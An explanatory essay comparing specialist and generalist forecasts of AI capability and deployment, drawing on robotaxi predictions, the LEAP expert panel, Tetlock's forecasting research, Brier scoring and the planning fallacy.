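# When AI specialists were too optimistic: self-driving cars, robots, economic adoption, and whether generalist forecasters did better

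## Specialists, generalists, and how a forecast about AI is scored

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern either what AI systems will be able to do or how widely people will use them. Researchers, engineers and company heads have published dated forecasts of both kinds for decades, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Some of the best-known forecasts expected progress too soon. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive told investors that he expected more than a million driverless Tesla taxis on the road in 2020, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) records that Waymo was the only company selling driverless rides in the United States in May 2025. In mathematics, progress came sooner than forecasters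 expected. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts in a 2022 tournament had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and practised outside forecasters had given it 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

These two cases don't establish that people close to AI overestimate its use and underestimate its abilities, or that outsiders would correct them. Musk was only one forecaster, he had cars to sell, and his announcement came with no outside forecast to compare it with. On the mathematics question, both groups' forecasts were far too low, and the outsiders' were lower. Testing the pattern requires many more cases, and care over who made each forecast, exactly what it was about, and how to measure its error.

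### Who counts as a specialist

A specialist works on the technology being forecast, as a researcher, an engineer or an industry decision-maker. A generalist is a forecaster without technical expertise in that field. Most members of open forecasting websites are generalists, and so are most superforecasters, people who proved accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Murphy and colleagues use "superforecaster" for anyone who finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or who built a very accurate record on the public site Good Judgment Open.

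Doubts about the value of expertise are older than AI forecasting. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would come next, which left it unclear what their expertise consisted of (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock is now one of Murphy's co-authors and faces the same question about AI experts.

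The same person can be a specialist on one question and a generalist on another. A machine-learning researcher is a specialist on benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare AI systems, but only a well-informed amateur on how many customer service agents American firms will employ in 2030. The specialist on that question is a labour economist, and vehicle regulation is a third field. One forecast can easily involve several fields, as Musk's robotaxi date did. According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he expected Tesla to satisfy itself by the second quarter of 2020 that its cars could drive themselves, and then to prove it to regulators. He had inside knowledge of the engineering, but he was guessing about how quickly officials would be persuaded, much as anyone else would have been.

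Whether someone is a specialist depends on the question. But many surveys classify people only once, by job, so an "expert" average on employment may include many computer scientists, and one on benchmarks may include many economists.

### What an AI system can do, and how much anyone uses it

A capability question is about whether an AI system can do a task at all. Examples are the Olympiad question and the question of the highest score any model will reach by a given date on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. One properly checked success settles such a question, even if nobody ever pays for the system.

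A deployment question asks how widely people will use, buy or rely on a system by a given date. For example, Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what percentage of US ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles will provide in 2027 and 2030, and what percentage of US work hours will involve help from generative AI. A single success barely changes such percentages. In April 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week, or roughly 36,000 a day. Murphy and colleagues calculated that this was 0.27% of an estimated 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips nationally.

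Some cases fall in between, such as a company that runs driverless cars only for riders it has invited. The cars can drive themselves, at least on the streets and in the weather where they operate, so a capability question about driverless trips there should resolve yes. The service has "launched" if the question requires only that passengers travel without a driver, but not if it requires that any member of the public can order a ride. A question about share of trips avoids this dispute, because a few hundred invited riders barely change the percentage. A forecast that driverless taxis will "be here" by some year has no right answer, because it doesn't specify what would count.

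### Writing the question down

Resolution criteria are rules, set before anyone forecasts, for what counts as the outcome and who decides it. A question is resolved once its outcome is known under those rules.

The FrontierMath question shows how many details must be settled in advance so that two people looking at the same facts in 2031 don't disagree about who was right. The score had to come from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the test. Only the three original tiers of difficulty counted, because Epoch was adding a harder fourth tier at the time, which would have lowered a model's average even if the model hadn't changed. If Epoch stopped publishing scores, at least three outside specialists in AI evaluation would help settle the answer. The organisers could also adjust or disqualify a result if the problems had been in a model's training data.

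Murphy and colleagues asked their panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. They then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of a rapid-progress world, which is a different quantity. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and nearly everyone else "moderate" would enter 23, while giving almost no chance to "rapid" being the most popular choice. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, describes the error and argues that respondents had probably misread a long and complicated question. The organisers reworded their document and maintained that the main findings were unaffected. They had already discarded a question on AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

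### Brier score and signed error

With the outcome known, there are two quite different things to measure: how far off the forecaster was, and in which direction.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* has an expected score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

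Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, without squaring, so it is positive for someone who expected too much and negative for someone who expected too little. For example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict whether driverless taxis will open in each of two cities by the end of the year. The taxis open in the first city but not in the second.

| | City 1 (opened) | City 2 (did not) | Brier score | Mean signed error |
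|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast | 80% | 80% | 0.34 | +0.3 |
| Ben's forecast | 20% | 20% | 0.34 | −0.3 |

Ana's errors are −0.2 and +0.8. Their squares are 0.04 and 0.64, which average to 0.34. Ben's errors are −0.8 and +0.2, so he gets the same Brier score, and both do worse than if they had forecast 50% each time. Yet Ana was too optimistic and Ben too pessimistic: her probabilities add up to 1.6 openings and his to 0.4, when the true number was one. The Brier score does not show this difference because it equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors, and squaring removes the sign. Ana's mean error is +0.3 and Ben's is −0.3, so both score 0.09 plus 0.25.

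Ranking forecasters by accuracy does not show whether specialists were too optimistic. An average signed error can, but only if it is calculated separately for questions about capability and questions about deployment. A third forecaster might give 20% to a capability that arrives and 80% to a deployment that does not. Her errors are −0.8 and +0.8, which average to zero, although she was badly wrong both times, in the pattern that the opening pair suggests.

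A single yes-or-no question can't reveal bias either. If the answer is no, every forecaster's error is zero or above, even a cautious forecaster's. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved no. A forecaster who had said 3% would have an error of +0.03, though 3% is hardly an optimistic forecast. Bias shows only over a series of questions, or on questions that ask for a quantity.

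When a forecast is a cost or a date, a lower number means more progress, so a negative error (forecast minus outcome) means the forecast was too optimistic. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. The true figure was $7.50, so both were too optimistic. Similarly, a forecast of 2020 for something that arrives in 2026 is optimistic and has an error of minus six years. One has to flip the sign of these errors before comparing them with errors on measures where a higher number means more progress.

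### What different kinds of evidence can prove

The best evidence on whom to believe comes from asking specialists and generalists the same question at about the same time. Both groups see the same wording and have the same news, so a difference in their errors comes from the forecasters rather than from what they were asked. The best example is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects from AI benchmarks to carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The widest gap between any two groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. Individuals from both groups also failed to beat two mechanical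 rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

A head-to-head comparison can show which group was nearer the truth and whether each group's forecasts were too high or too low, but not why. It can also count one mistake several times. If one advance in language models raises scores on four benchmarks, a group that did not foresee the advance will look wrong on all four.

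Much of the remaining evidence compares a single group's forecasts with the outcome, which is enough to show whether that group guessed too high or too low. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, where the actual best was 40.7%, and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where it was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the median was 20 points too low. These respondents leaned low, though only slightly on mathematics. The figures can't show whether another group would have leaned lower still, and more figures of the same kind wouldn't help. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often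 things happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. That is an impressive record for crowds, but it doesn't show how specialists would have done on the same questions.

A group's revision of its own forecasts is even weaker evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale for the second time in nine months. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes suggest that both groups now think their earlier answers were too low, but those answers may still prove right by 2040.

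It is especially easy to read too much into a forecast date that slips, which is the most common kind of revision. Suppose an engineer gives a product a 20% chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance that it arrives within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so the engineer's median estimate is about three years away. Each year the product fails to arrive, that estimate slips by another year, even though the engineer's reasoning contains no error.

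Lists of famous misses can show that a given person named a given date and was wrong, but they can't yield an error rate, because bold forecasts get the attention and nobody keeps a list of the dull ones that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what its editors call the "loudest" public predictions about AI. In September 2026 it had five settled entries, one hit and four misses. Some statements remembered as forecasts were really targets. Chris Urmson, the director of Google's self-driving car project, set a target without attaching a probability to it when he told a conference in 2015 that his son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", according to MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020*.

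### The LEAP panel

The most ambitious attempt to collect head-to-head forecasts about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. At launch it had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. By the definition above, only some of them are specialists on any one question. But Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the four expert groups' forecasts, so mixing them is less of a concern.

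Roughly once a month, panellists receive a survey of five or six questions and write out the reasons for their answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. For most quantities, panellists give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, which shows the organisers how sure they are. Yes-or-no forecasts get a Brier score, and the most accurate forecasters can win prizes. People who agree to this much work may differ from those who decline. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts the organisers set out to represent but 8% of those who replied. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the intended group but 28% of those who replied. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results.

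LEAP has few outcomes so far. Murphy and colleagues expect to judge accuracy chiefly as questions resolve in 2027 and 2030, and many deadlines are much later. The tenth survey, from June and July 2026, included questions about deaths from disease in 2050 and American life expectancy in 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Where no outside data exist, the organisers plan to use the panel's estimate on the resolution date as the answer, so the forecasters will in effect be scoring themselves on those questions.

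A few forecasts come due soon. In the spring of 2026, panellists forecast the length of the longest software task an AI model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

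## The case that specialists expect deployment too soon and generalists correct for it

Until more of LEAP's questions resolve, the argument for preferring generalists on AI dates rests mainly on older research about politics. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) summed up that research in their *Harvard Business Review* article *Superforecasting*, writing that "talented generalists often outperform specialists in making forecasts". Applied to AI, the argument is that specialists name dates that are too early because they can picture each step between a working system and its release. Generalists, who can't picture those steps, ask how long such things usually take and so make more accurate forecasts.

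### What Tetlock measured

Tetlock published his first study in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, according to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and experts divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and discrimination (whether high probabilities went to the things that happened), as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

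The average expert did only slightly better than someone who assigned equal probability to each of three possible outcomes, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts did no better in their own field than outside it, but their style of thinking did make a difference. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Gardner and Tetlock concluded that the benefit of knowledge levels off at about what an attentive reader of a good newspaper knows, and that the further value of a doctorate or a Nobel Prize is "disconcertingly close to zero".

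That is a poor result for experts, but it doesn't show that generalists do better, because no practised amateurs took part. The only unsophisticated forecasters were Berkeley undergraduates, and the experts beat them easily. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the answer options made random guessing look better than it is, because they left out absurd outcomes, such as growth of a million per cent, on which a guesser would have wasted points.

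The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited amateur volunteers and gave them practice at forecasting. It was one of five university groups that IARPA funded between 2011 and 2015 to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and it won in all four years. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes its methods. Short training courses improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, partly by telling people to consider several reference classes, or sets of similar past cases. Forecasters did better in teams than alone, and the project put each year's superforecasters into teams of their own. It also used formulas to combine individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records.

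*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), from the research consultancy Arb, found that it is a misconception that the project's superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The study behind the claim compared the project's best formula for combining forecasts, which drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, with an internal prediction market, in which analysts traded on outcomes and the price served as the forecast. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, the two groups did about equally well. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, by two Good Judgment managers (Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler), put the formula's advantage at 34.7% over 139 questions and confirmed that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

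It is also unclear how many of the analysts were specialists on the questions they answered. A commenter on Arb's review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

The project's success is even weaker evidence about optimism. Mellers and colleagues report that more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and selection came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgements. If all the engineers in a field tend to predict deployment two years too early, removing the scatter still leaves their average forecast two years too early.

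### From politics to technology

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that skill at forecasting one subject doesn't necessarily transfer to another. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Practised non-experts on Metaculus appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 forecasts, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, but in the best study Arb found, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Arb's reviewers thought expertise might help more in machine learning than in other subjects, though they were only 40% confident in their suggestion to look for competent practitioners who like forecasting.

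Tetlock himself later found that specialists clearly outperformed generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. It measured how well each group separated the countries that acquired the weapons from those that did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Over 25 years the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89, a wider gap than over five years. On borders the specialists had no consistent advantage, and both groups' accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75 as the period lengthened.

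The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps most when causes are moderately regular, an explanation Tetlock and colleagues find convincing. Building a nuclear bomb has a short list of requirements, such as the industrial means and leaders who think the weapon is worth the sanctions. Borders change for more local reasons than anyone can master. The case for generalists on AI deployment therefore holds only if deployment resembles border change, with a different mayor, insurer, union or accident deciding the outcome in each place. If a short list of requirements explains most launches, specialists should do better.

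The generalists' errors on nuclear weapons also went in both directions. They gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of acquiring the bomb and Japan 10%, compared with the specialists' 6% and 5%, and neither country acquired it. The generalists gave India 54%, compared with the specialists' 75%, and India did acquire it. The generalists' forecasts were closer to 50%, so they were too high for most countries that never built a weapon and too low for those that did.

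### Planning from the inside

People can estimate how long a project will take by working through its steps or by looking up how long similar projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in 1979, and forecasters now call the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects ran late.

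*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured how far 37 psychology students, all close to finishing their honours theses, underestimated the time they still needed. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished within their own best estimate. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, the students gave estimates averaging 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case estimate.

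The students' estimates still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. If specialists' forecasts for AI products behave the same way, it may be better to multiply their predicted times by some factor (about 1.6 in the students' case) than to replace their forecasts with someone else's.

In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the optimistic bias by telling students to connect their past experience with the task at hand. They also asked observers to predict when other people would finish. The observers relied more on past experience, as the theory predicts, but overestimated how long the others would take. The outside view can therefore overcorrect and produce dates that are too late.

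Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about the current one. This method works only if people agree on which projects are similar. Driverless taxis could be compared with new car models, ride-hailing apps or earlier AI products, and each comparison gives a different date.

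### Five conditions that will each probably be met

A launch usually needs several things to go right by the same date. For a company to open a driverless taxi service to the public in a particular city by the end of next year, the software has to be safe without a driver, the regulator has to grant a permit, a factory has to deliver the cars, an insurer has to cover them, and the cost of a trip has to fall far enough to keep the service open. If each condition has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who judges each condition likely can easily conclude that the launch is likely too, even though it will probably miss the date.

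In practice the conditions are rarely independent. A serious accident would harm the safety case, the permit and the insurance, and a good safety record would help all three. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and each condition has a 95% chance of being met in a good year and a 65% chance in a bad one. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five rises to (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵)/2, or about 44%. If the five always succeed or fail together, it is 80%. The chance can also fall below the 33% for independent conditions if meeting one makes another less likely, as when extra months of safety testing use up the money for the cars.

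The answer is 33% again if each 80% is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier ones have, because the figures then already include the correlation. For example, the permit would have an 80% chance once the software is safe, and the insurance would have an 80% chance once both of those are in place.

By the same arithmetic, at least one company in an industry is more likely to launch than any particular company is. If two companies each have an independent 33% chance of launching, the chance that at least one does is about 55%.

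Writing out the steps to an outcome, as a company's roadmap does, can make the outcome seem more probable. In one of Tetlock's exercises, experts judged whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock split the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, according to Collins. The total for foxes, otherwise the better forecasters, was 2.09.

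### A good demonstration and an unusable product

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through ten demonstrations without a failure. A household that uses it twice a day will see about seven failures a year. A taxi service that gave 36,000 rides a day, as Waymo did in April 2025, would have 360 failed rides a day at the same success rate.

Whether people will tolerate this depends on how much harm a failure does and who is there to catch it. A bad film recommendation wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time. A robot that drops one plate in a hundred is a nuisance, but one that drops one patient in a hundred is unusable. The machine also saves no labour if someone has to watch all hundred runs to catch the bad one.

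Demonstrations are also weak evidence of how rarely a system fails. A system that fails once in 100 runs has a 74% chance of completing 30 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 will almost certainly complete them too, so someone who watches 30 successful runs can hardly tell the two apart. A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000. A laboratory can therefore have an impressive system for years before it knows whether the system is reliable enough to be a product.

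Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, has made this argument for years. He gave a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, the subtitle "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient". In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he writes that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

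A company can launch before it has eliminated the rare failures if it pays people to deal with them. Brooks describes three groups who do this for Waymo: agents whom passengers can call, staff who send the cars instructions (for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power), and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. Unless the failures become rarer, these groups have to grow with the fleet.

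### Waiting for everything else

Even a reliable machine may be of little use until its surroundings change. Economists use the term "complements" for the other things a machine needs to be useful. Their standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

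David's explanation was that factories had been built around steam power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings. That meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had little reason to replace it quickly.

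Cars were also slow to spread. Poor roads and factories that built less than one vehicle per worker limited early European cars to the wealthy, according to CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*.

For AI, the complements include permits, liability rules, retrained staff and usable company data. The clearest example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. The three researchers don't treat this delay as fixed and want to know how testing could become faster. A forecaster who assumes past delays will continue would miss a reform that shortened trials.

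Complements also affect some measures of adoption more than others. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* distinguishes how many firms and workers adopt AI from how deeply it changes their work. A firm can buy AI subscriptions in an afternoon, but reorganising a department around AI may take years.

### The claim that the error changes sign

In a stronger version of this view, specialists recognize how fast AI systems improve, which generalists underrate, but overlook how slowly institutions adopt them. If so, specialists should be better at forecasting what AI will be able to do by a given date, and generalists at forecasting how many people will be using it.

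Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the transformation of society to be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change" more than by capabilities. Many heads of AI companies, they write, believe that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made the argument about adoption at greater length a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). There they separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from people's decisions to use them, and expect the economic effects to take decades. Dan Williams similarly notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go.

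Brooks estimates how long each stage takes. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A "gold rush" often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. He argues that people go wrong when they apply the time scale of one stage to another, for example by expecting adoption to move as fast as the gold rush. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, rode in a Google prototype in 2012, and took a Waymo in San Francisco in 2026, when such cars were still a tiny share of the traffic there. In an earlier essay, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalls that one of his own results from 40 years before took 30 years to start becoming practical.

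Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every year, so he applies the same test to himself. But he chose these examples, and a list of technologies that succeeded slowly can't show how often technologies spread quickly. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. He could say that whether or not they were getting shorter, so his answer isn't evidence either way.

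There is some direct evidence on the capability half of the case. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, and continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. But Steinhardt and the open Metaculus crowd were among the best calibrated. Most of that crowd are generalists, so being a generalist was evidently not enough to produce the error.

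Relying on past rates of change could explain why generalists might underestimate AI capabilities but forecast deployment about right. This method works well while change stays slow but badly when it accelerates. If that is the explanation, generalists have no special insight into institutions, and would miss a sudden surge in adoption just as they missed the surge in test scores.

None of these writers compares specialists with generalists on deployment. Brooks blames much of the confusion on people "not steeped in technology understanding", who would count as generalists. *The missing quadrant* has three authors who, like Brooks, work on the technology themselves and expect slow adoption. The essays make a good case that deployment lags behind capability, but they argue much less convincingly that specialists overlook the lag.

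The explanations all predict missed dates, but they differ on whose dates will be furthest off and on which questions. Most can be tested with specialists' forecasts alone, by comparing different kinds of products or forecasters. Testing for the change of sign requires signed errors from both specialists and generalists on both kinds of question. The near-tie in the 2022 tournament doesn't rule out this change, since each group could have been more accurate on a different kind of question.

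| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning from the inside | The earliest dates come from people forecasting their own products | Specialists with no project of their own are just as early |
| Chained requirements | Errors grow with the number of separate parties that must act by the date | Questions with a single condition miss by as much |
| Rare failures | The longest delays fall between a good demonstration and unsupervised use, above all where mistakes are costly | Products that tolerate mistakes arrive just as late |
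| Slow complements | Forecasts of changed work and output are further off than forecasts of purchases or trials | Output changes as soon as firms buy the system |
| Change of sign | Specialists are too high on deployment but not on capability; generalists are too low on capability but close on deployment | Both groups err in the same direction on each kind of question, by similar amounts |

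## The case that expertise is not the cause, and that a late forecast can still be right

All five explanations in the table assume that specialists predicted dates that were too early. One rival view is that expertise had little to do with the errors, because people with something to sell made the famous missed predictions and people looking for misses collected them. Another view accepts that the specialists were early but considers this a minor error, because what they predicted would still happen.

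### Executives and researchers

A company head who announces a date is usually also raising money, hiring engineers or reassuring shareholders. An early date helps with all of these, and missing it does little harm if a product eventually appears. A researcher who fills in a survey has no such reason to name an early date. Both count as specialists, so an average of specialists' forecasts can mix two different kinds.

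Three of the four missed forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger came from company heads. Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code.

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August Musk endorsed a post saying that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Murphy and colleagues compared claims like these with the LEAP panel's answers. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, well below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

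They also acknowledged that the two sets of forecasts can't be compared directly, since the leaders were not answering LEAP's questions. Altman expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, but didn't say what would count. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in spring 2026, it specified a commercially available system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected it in 2050 if so. Some of the two-decade gap may come from the definition, but probably not all of it.

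Working for an AI company doesn't seem to be enough to make people forecast early dates. The panel's 76 industry members included 20 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of the four expert groups on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. The institute found no sign that industry staff were systematically more optimistic than economists. But 20 people is a small sample, and the comparison pooled them with the other 56 industry members. If company heads really are more optimistic than their staff, we can't tell from public statements whether they claim more than they believe or whether unusually confident people are the ones who end up running AI companies.

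The panel can also be wrong by being too cautious. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the set was small and a reader pointed out that this meant five problems solved. So company heads may have exaggerated while the researchers were too cautious.

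Another weakness of the seller explanation is that some of the boldest forecasts in the history of AI came from scholars. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources for many of them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines, in an explosive advance of science. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994.

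Muehlhauser also found that other famous quotations were less bold in context or of doubtful authenticity. Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough surroundings or face-to-face contact. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and later called the quotation made up.

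A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Most were therefore much more cautious than the quotations suggest. But 59% expected such machines by 2022 at the latest, which was too early, even though they had no product to launch.

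### How to collect nothing but optimists

Suppose a household robot will arrive in 2030, and 100 engineers have forecast the date. Fifty said 2025 and fifty said 2035, so their average error is zero. Someone who lists the failed predictions in 2026 will find only the fifty that were too optimistic. The other fifty are just as wrong, but nobody can show that until the robot arrives. Even a careful and fair compiler would get this result, because a list made only of dates that passed without the event will contain only optimists, whatever the whole group believed.

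The AI forecasts that reach the public are skewed toward early dates. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives several reasons. People who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect it in a hundred. Among authors writing about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, and the others will write about something else. Skeptical forecasts can also be left out of the record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. A collection of AI predictions listed Kurzweil's forecast but not Kapor's.

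The effect is probably real but modest. AI Impacts estimated that the median prediction for human-level AI is less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys. It called the comparison rough and did not try to control for most other differences between the two. A bias of that size could explain much of the error in a robot forecast that was off by five years, but very little of the error in Good's forecast.

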